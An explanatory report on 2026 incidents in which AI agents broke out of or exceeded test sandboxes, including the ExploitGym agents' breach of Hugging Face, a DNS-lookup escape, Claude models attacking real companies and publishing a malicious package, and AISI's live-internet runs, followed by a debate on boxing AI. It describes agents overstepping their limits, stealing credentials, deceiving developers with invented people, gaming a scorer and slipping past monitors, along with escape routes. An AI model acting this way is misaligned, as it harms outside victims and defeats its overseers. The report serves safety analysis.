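On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another previously unknown flaw to give themselves administrator rights on the package server. They then installed add-ons that let them run commands there. A security alert the next day led staff to discover the agents, the message board and the agents' use of the server to reach other systems, but the staff on call let the run continue.

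The server failed on 4 July under the agents' traffic. Staff then found an unauthorised account and the add-ons, took the server offline, cancelled the shared login and blocked the route to administrator rights. They brought up a rebuilt server early on 6 July, and the rebuild also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. Staff had wiped the server but not the weights of the model that drove most of the later attack. That model had been in training while the board and the internet access were available.

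### The attack on Hugging Face

The rebuilt server no longer gave agents the shared login, but they could still create folders on it. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents saw it and replied by creating their own folders. METR counted more than 50 agents and over a thousand messages on the server within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

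OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent of them used the board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined it. About 700 agents took part in all. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

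The agents divided up the work. On 9 July an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and began assigning jobs, which the recipients often split up and passed on. METR estimates that this agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also made up commands such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work, with mixed success.

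On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machines their containers ran in. OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent from connecting to the internet directly, so it went through the package server, the same route as before.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next morning an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their passwords when they processed it. That afternoon, another agent exploited a different flaw in the same process to run commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's computers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords for the company's databases and internal messaging.

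Some agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. OpenAI describes one that paused because Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. In another exchange, one agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, though many of the agents apparently found stealing passwords more acceptable than writing to a person.

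Other agents refused to join, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals did not stop the attack. A group of this size can break into a company even if some members decline, and each agent that joins can share a password or technique that helps the others.

The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped running at about the same time. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

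### What the agents were after

The agents could soon calculate the flag for any task, but they expected an automated scorer to reject it. According to the published description of ExploitGym, a correct solution must also use the intended vulnerability. No one could do that honestly on the impossible tasks, so the agents tried to fool the scorer.

METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort. Hugging Face hosts records of AI models taking similar tests, and the agents hoped these records would contain clues to how the scorer worked. The agent that assigned the most work also hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be running the programs it had to attack, in which case it could replace them with easier ones. It lost interest when the agents found no connection.

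The agents broke into another company to get past a check that OpenAI had never installed. According to METR, they could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on the agents' motive. The technical report describes agents looking for solutions online. The shorter account also calls this a primary driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had the right flags because of their beliefs about the scorer. This second explanation is close to METR's view.

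Keeping answers off the internet could reduce the temptation for agents that mainly want answers, but it would have changed little here because these agents already had them. An honest way to end an impossible task would have addressed their motive more directly. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### What METR could not examine

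METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their work to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw were from 7 July onwards. This excluded the training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

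METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. So it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that these assistants made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One played down a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it. METR saw no sign that its assistants were lying, but could not rule it out.

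The counts of agents and messages are probably close to the true figures, since METR checked a sample and estimated that it had more than 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The account of motive is less certain because it rests on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect why they acted, and on what the assistants highlighted.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the text notes it. It also says that some editing decisions were influenced by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but that it stands by its findings.

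### Five and a half hours on 19 July

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected.

Meanwhile, agents were gaining access to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They used these to make themselves administrators again. Agents also used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and reach the computer it was running on.

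This time the monitoring worked, but the response was slow. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the alert came at 12:03 and the shutdown began at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. At 14:43 agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 16:48 they had created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, one of them solved its assigned exercise with the intended kind of attack.

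On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts made by the agents and disabled 311 areas of the package server that the agents had used for messages. They found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after its own break-in, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

### The first pause and the new rules

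OpenAI removed the package server from its research containers and initially blocked all their outbound traffic. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked away their weights. It also paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI announced rules on 18 August under which automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

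If staff had applied the second limit to the alert on 19 July, they would have paused the run by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But the strictest version of the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and staff might not have rated this one as severe because it reported unusual requests involving accounts on the package server. In June, staff had already linked the activity to agents when they let the run continue, so a deadline would have helped only if it also changed their judgement of the danger.

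Before the attack, OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have called in the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the incident is not a fair test of how they would handle a less familiar attack. A model might also learn to hide its intentions from such monitors, though Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make this less likely.

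Some restrictions continued after the two-week pause. On 26 August OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller-scale training to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

### The escape of 20 September

Less than a month later, another agent got out while working on an information-search task during training. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent, which was not allowed to use the internet, found a way to send queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver.

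A DNS resolver looks up the numerical address for a website's name. If it doesn't have the address, it queries outside servers. The name in a lookup can be more than 200 characters long, which is enough for a short question, and the reply can carry text back. A sandbox that blocks web pages but allows DNS lookups therefore still has a narrow connection to the internet.

Engineers have known about this kind of channel for many years, so the agent did not need to discover a new class of flaw. One configuration of METR's system for running agents answers every lookup with a stand-in address. This would probably have closed the route because the lookup would not have to leave the sandbox.

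The known consequences were small compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but Kahn sees the escape as evidence that the improvements announced in August were not enough. OpenAI had said it was building its new controls so that compromising one component would not give an agent access to the internet. In this case, a single gap in the network rules gave an agent that access, at least for short messages.

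OpenAI stopped the affected run and published a report on 25 September, five days after the escape. It then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. It will resume training only after it has confirmed that the gap is closed and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to look for weaknesses). The second pause was broader than the first in that OpenAI also stopped all inference (any running of a model, including outside training) for its most capable models, according to Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for self-improving AI.

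Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend, on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about the claim. Even if the evidence is right, it would not show whether the agent had escaped from a sandbox or already had internet access.

### Disclosures in October and November

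In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The four incidents may not all have been breakouts, since agents can also reach private data through internet access they are allowed to use.

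On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent wrote them after a reset of its context, the text that serves as its working memory. It never ran the scripts or sent an email, so nothing got out. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to protect the model from hostile text (prompt injections).

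California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI two days earlier. Inc. Russia reports that the suit refers to at least 80 cyber incidents and accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate isolation. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. The figure of 80 is an allegation that no court has tested. It also includes incidents that weren't breakouts, such as the German wiki case, in which the agents had permission to read the web.

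OpenAI has also started a pilot programme that could fill some of the gaps in METR's investigation. The programme will give METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will be able to study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

By mid-November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was reportedly delayed, but the company had not confirmed a link to the incidents. A delay alone would not show whether OpenAI had restarted the training it paused in September.

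### Comparing the causes

OpenAI repaired the flaws it found in the package server, but agents found new ones. Better software would have slowed the agents down, but developers can't repair flaws they don't know about. OpenAI had more control over its response. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board in late May and the containment on 20 July. If staff had stopped the runs and investigated the board before 8 July, they would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

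The table leaves out the GitHub post because conflicting instructions explain it at least as well as any of these causes. A dash means there is no clear evidence for a cause.

| Case | Flaw in a permitted service | Gap in network rules | Gap in monitoring | Slow human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 2024 | – | Yes. The agent could reach the software that managed the test. | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | – | Yes. The model got past a limit to a few chosen services. | Possibly. The researcher learned of the escape from the model's email. | – |
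| OpenAI's package server, May to early July 2026 | Yes. Agents used one flaw to reach the internet and another to become administrators. | Yes. The server could contact addresses that agents chose. | Yes. Monitors of the models' reasoning did not cover the ExploitGym tests. | Yes. Neither the sighting in May nor the alert in June stopped the runs. |
| Hugging Face, 8–13 July 2026 | Yes. The rebuilt server had further flaws. | Yes. The rules blocked direct connections but not those made through the server. | Yes. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. | Yes. Tests had resumed before those in charge understood the message board. |
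| OpenAI's own network, 19 July 2026 | Yes. Agents could read secret keys left on the package server. | – | No. An alert went off. | Yes. The shutdown began more than five and a half hours later. |
| Chatbot queries, 20 September 2026 | – | Yes. Address lookups could carry messages out. | – | – |

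## What have agents done when their sandbox was open to the internet?

Agents can do harm online without breaking out of their sandbox. In several tests in 2026, agents could reach the internet because the sandbox was misconfigured. In other tests, the testers connected the sandbox on purpose, and the agents used the connection in ways the testers had not foreseen.

### The environment Anthropic thought was sealed

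Irregular, a security firm, builds and helps run some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent plays a part in a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find the flag. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment were online.

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies but doesn't explain how it arose. Neither company noticed until July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its records. Either company could have found the error beforehand by trying to load a public web page from the test machines.

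The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack. This would have been harmless in a sealed environment, where the model could reach only systems that belonged to the exercise. On the open internet, a model that treated every reachable system as a permitted target could attack other people's systems.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in through basic weaknesses. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

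Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent some of that company's login details to the model, which used them to enter the company's database. The model had not targeted the company and had no information about it when it published the package.

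An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into outside systems. It had no honest way to finish the task, like OpenAI's agents, whose tasks were impossible.

Anthropic missed the January case at first because its search left out a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

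The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. The January case strengthens this criticism, since it went unnoticed for at least six months.

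OpenAI was also using Irregular's tests, and OpenAI (2026) describes a very similar case in which its model attacked a real website because the address matched a fictional target's name. The model then operated the site with login details it had found. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents in the same environment had involved other labs, which OpenAI does not name. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several developers at once if each assumes the supplier has checked the network.

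### Did the models know their targets were real?

Anthropic's first account, on 30 July, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took them at their word. It later said that it should not have used this evidence to make such strong claims about what the models believed.

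Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model may mistake the real date for a made-up one if its training data end earlier.

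The model needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, and when these failed, it found an email provider that did not require one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised while doing this that the package collection was real.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5's stated belief by editing the evidence and restarting the run from various points. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

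Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier part of the run. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic regards this as evidence that the original model was biased toward interpretations that justified continuing. But the copies presumably also hadn't seen the false statement that there was no internet access, which could explain part of the difference.

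Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but mistakenly treated it as a permitted target because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of permitted targets might therefore have prevented the most damaging of these incidents.

The research model first concluded that it was on a full copy of the internet. It later noticed that the system it had broken into was unrelated to the exercise, decided that the target was real and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when the company reran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack more often than not, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

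Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' chains of thought after a run. The monitor caught the other incidents it was tested on but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

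Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in the model's training. It found biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning runs, but this did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it. In OpenAI's training runs, by contrast, probing and cheating did become more common.

### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. It wanted to compare an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, each in a virtual machine that separated the agent from AISI's other systems. According to OpenAI, the agents had to get through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The instructions identified the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits.

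AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the public versions of the models, to measure what the models could do without them. But AISI did not tell the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with safety training.

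An action was unsanctioned if it went beyond the scope of the test. Downloading a tool was allowed, but signing up for an outside service to find another way into the simulated network was not. According to OpenAI, AISI counted two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them. In one, the model put attack code on a server it had made reachable from the public internet. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system used it.

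In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent real people messages and files intended to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

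The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but said "the margin between failure and success was narrow" in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being careful.

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. No agent had tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so a stronger virtual machine would not have helped.

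### What the 8 per cent measures

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. The average conceals large differences between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The other models took no unsanctioned actions in these runs, but that is only weak reassurance. If they took such actions in 5 per cent of runs, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 44 independent runs.

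The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub login token that another lab's agent had left in public. An agent that found such help may have acted differently than it would have without it, so ten runs with unsanctioned actions are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

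The test was also very different from ordinary use. AISI had instructed the agents to attack computers and had removed filters that the public products normally have. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going out of scope. That error doesn't fully explain the behavior, since some agents acted the same way when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly.

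For these reasons, nobody can use the 8 per cent figure to predict how often an agent looking up rainfall data will attack a stranger's system. It is more useful to people who test hacking agents, because they may create the same conditions unintentionally.

### Government websites

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened public and non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) mentions the case but does not specify what internet access the agent was supposed to have. The Associated Press also reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

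The portal's owner has to deal with the same intrusion whatever access was intended, but the intended access determines which remedy would work for OpenAI.

### A simulated attack by GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September AISI published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in which everything the agent could reach was simulated, including the open-source projects and their developers. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, then proposed attacking targets outside the test.

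Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked for one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified a problem.

Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking is safer only if the agent waits for a real answer.

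A simulation lets testers repeat the same situation and change one detail at a time. When AISI changed the instructions to restrict Astra to a list of local systems, the agent still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Running this experiment on the live internet would be irresponsible because each repetition might harm somebody.

The 29.2 per cent figure also depends on how the simulated people behaved. This kind of attack usually succeeds only if a reviewer accepts the malicious code. The simulated reviewers sometimes did, while the real maintainer in July refused. More suspicious simulated reviewers would have produced a lower figure, even if Astra had tried just as often.

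The figure can't be compared directly with the 8 per cent from July, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action in July and counted completed attacks in September. The ranking of models can also change with the setting. OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Both results could be correct, since neither AISI's simulation nor OpenAI's tests cover everything an agent might do.

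Help Net Security reports that AISI says the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. If so, it could attack real targets at a higher or lower rate than simulated ones.

Anthropic ran into the same problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as simulated, so Anthropic can't tell from the statement alone whether the newer models would stop if their targets were real.

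Simulations based on past incidents can also miss new kinds of failure. Before July, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. AISI says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent open problem.

### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing its transcripts. It soon resumed internal tests but suspended external tests of unreleased models for several weeks. On 31 August it said that external testing had resumed with new safeguards, according to Reuters. Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had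 resumed by 31 August.

Outside testers must now meet set requirements before running an unreleased Claude model without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include an exercise with no permitted solution, to check whether a model stops or looks for a victim elsewhere.

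METR will investigate the four Claude incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, compared with the six days it had for its work at OpenAI. METR will be able to study transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This should give it a better chance of finding what Anthropic's own review missed.

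OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, including when testers may have internet access or weaker safeguards. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and is writing a paper on how to contain such tests.

AISI already set detailed limits on network access in all its other evaluations. It now plans to do the same in its cyber ranges and to require a specific reason for any internet access. It is also introducing monitors that can block out-of-scope actions during a test, and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. These measures would have addressed most of what went wrong in July, though an agent can still misuse a website it is allowed to reach.

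AISI switched off the internet for a later test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI made another configuration error, which gave the models more initial access to the network's internal systems than intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short. The error made the results harder to interpret, but it gave the models no route to anyone else's computers because the internet was off.

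## Should such systems be connected to the internet at all?

AISI's configuration error in the Zero Energy test could not hurt anyone outside the test because internet access was off. This protection is the simplest argument for isolating AI systems. Researchers were already debating isolation in 2021, when OpenAI trained a model to browse the live web.

### The quarrel over WebGPT

WebGPT had live web access during and after training. Nakano and colleagues, who built it, thought it was too weak to do much harm but expected much more capable models to be more dangerous. They wrote that as models improve, developers should face a heavier burden of proof before giving them web access, "even at train time".

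The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was appalled, and thought even an average person should understand that the first rule of AI safety is not to give an AI access to the internet. A reader agreed that connecting an AGI in training might be fatal, but replied that there had to be a line somewhere. On LessWrong, somebody asked whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 out of the box. One commenter concluded that the organisations likely to build AGI don't practise boxing.

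Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, responded to this kind of criticism in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), which proposed work on language models that rarely state falsehoods. He took the worry seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would make much difference, and these would seriously hinder research. He also thought that connecting weak models would let researchers discover problems and practise assessing risks while the stakes were low.

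Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, quoted this passage in the comments on a later post, Hilton's *common misconceptions about openai*. He agreed that boxing was burdensome, but he thought OpenAI's job was to lead by taking the obvious precautions. He feared that a willingness to skip them because the burden seemed "kinda high" would cause human extinction. He knew of no other project that trained a model so directly on internet access, except perhaps one at the start-up Adept, so he doubted that avoiding such research would sacrifice much.

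Both men could accept that WebGPT was almost harmless, because they were mostly arguing about its indirect effects. Suppose WebGPT had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, while some later model would have a one-in-100 chance if developers connected it during training. If WebGPT's example made them 0.1 percentage points more likely to connect it, the example added 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the risk, which is 10,000 times the direct risk. But suppose there was already an even chance that they would connect the later model, and experience with WebGPT cut the one-in-100 risk by 1 per cent. That would remove 0.5 × 0.0001, or one in 20,000, which is five times what the example added. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

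The value of that experience depends on whether weak models give useful warnings about strong ones. Hilton thought OpenAI's leaders differed from many alignment researchers partly because they expected slower progress and had more faith in learning from experiments. A commenter objected that alignment is hard because the evidence will come too late, since a system can look fine at first and go wrong later. Another reader doubted that evidence of power-seeking would come too late, and said that alignment researchers were divided on this.

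The events of 2026 partly support Hilton. Agents cheated, probed their surroundings and wrote to strangers' websites well before anything catastrophic happened, and Nakano and colleagues had predicted one version of this. But low-stakes experience helps only if people respond to it, and staff at OpenAI did not act in time on the warnings they had in May and June.

### ChatGPT plugins and the missing case for boxing

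In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which connected it to outside services such as travel booking and grocery shopping. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could fetch pages but not fill in forms. Unlike WebGPT, ChatGPT was a public product and was connected to the internet after training.

Some people on LessWrong blamed safety researchers for the lack of resistance. One commenter said Yudkowsky had convinced technological optimists that boxing would fail, and they then decided not to bother with it. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky about superintelligence, but wondered whether a strong push for boxing would have delayed plugins by a year or two. The commenter thought nobody could know, but found it strange to complain about the lack of a precaution that nobody had demanded.

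Another commenter proposed training a model on data with no information about people or computers, testing it in a sandbox and selling the games or art it made. Safety researchers replied that this might gain a little time but would not work for extremely superhuman systems. A third commenter thought an imperfect box could still slow things down or give warnings, and objected to dismissing every flawed measure.

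The critics' account oversimplifies the history. Shulman still favoured boxing after losing his game to Yudkowsky, and Babcock and colleagues published containment guidelines in 2017. Another participant in these discussions said people broadly agreed that a box would not hold an improving AI for long, but not on whether to use one in the meantime, perhaps to gain months or years. The critics are right, though, that few people were pressing AI companies to box the models they already had, or to publish how they did it.

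More pressure might not have worked, because OpenAI and its competitors wanted the most capable models they could get, and a model that can look things up is more useful than one that can't. When Cannell proposed raising agents in ignorance of the internet, a reader raised a similar objection, citing economic incentives and WebGPT itself. Cannell replied that the industry's current direction was no argument against changing it, just as people on a train heading for a collision should change course or jump.

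Security has since outweighed commercial pressure at least once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", and that its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it covered. OpenAI accepted these costs after its agents had broken into another company. They would have been much harder to justify to its investors before the break-in. OpenAI has also spent this money mainly on securing research and training, and customers can still buy models that browse the internet. Advocates of isolation may therefore have more success asking for it during training than in products.

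### What Yudkowsky and Soares say now

Yudkowsky still thinks a box could not hold a superintelligence, and he no longer expects developers to try. He and Nate Soares make both points in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They say that companies are "making every effort to hook their AIs to the internet" because an AI that can read email and browse makes more money. They argue that if one company refused, a more reckless one would control the future, and that with so many connected AIs, people could not monitor all the interactions. They recall when "Pollyannas" could get away with saying nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI directly to the internet.

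They are too generous to the companies when they write that AIs don't get internet access during training, although the computers used for training are online. WebGPT had such access in 2021, and OpenAI later gave some agents in its research environment controlled access to the web.

Their second answer develops the old dilemma about useful output. Suppose a boxed superintelligence may speak only to Alice, who hopes to get miraculous new technology from it. She will have to do things she doesn't fully understand, so she becomes the AI's "arms and legs". They argue that any influence useful enough to produce the technology can also do harm, though they say readers often take this as the narrower claim that the AI would manipulate her. Checking the invention, they add, would be like trying to understand a machine built by hostile aliens.

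The argument is hard to answer for a system that far ahead of people. It is weaker for current agents, because people can still check much of their work and their level of access makes a large practical difference. An agent that can only give Alice a table of rainfall figures can mislead her, but it can't publish a malicious package. Yudkowsky and Soares write that once people let an AI affect the world, "you lose the safety in the process", but in 2026 some forms of access reduce safety much more than others.

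### Opening test sandboxes on purpose

In August 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside organisations during tests, some security specialists suggested giving test sandboxes controlled internet access. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes this as a major shift, because technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation.

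Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argued that measuring what a model can do requires testing it in conditions as close as possible to the real threat, which for certain models means realistic online environments, including the internet. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said that models were already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and "the damage is done".

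Lahav's argument has some support. Models can notice that they are in a simulation, and a simulation contains only the opportunities its designers thought of. AISI learned from its live-internet runs that a model would invent people to get malicious code into an open-source project. If nobody had seen this in a test, the first warning might have come from an agent run by a criminal or a customer.

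But strangers bore the risk of that discovery without being asked. A company can accept risks to its own computers, but it can't consent on behalf of a volunteer who maintains software or a firm whose web address resembles a fictional target's. Limiting a test to willing targets wouldn't be enough if the model could still reach everyone else. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal that there may be victims nobody knows about.

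Neither Charosky's argument nor Lahav's settles whether such systems should be connected. Damage already done doesn't make the next test any less harmful, and testers could get much of the realism Lahav wants from real companies that agree to be attacked, using a proxy to block access to everyone else. Security firms already test human-run attacks with the target's written permission. Once a live test has revealed a new kind of behaviour, testers can also study it in simulation, as AISI did in September with supply-chain attacks. But some behaviours appear only on the open internet, and no controlled test will find all of them.

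TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) points out that Lahav's firm, Irregular, has an interest in the debate, since its own misconfigurations let models onto the internet. Lahav may still be right, but Semafor reports that Irregular itself has cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

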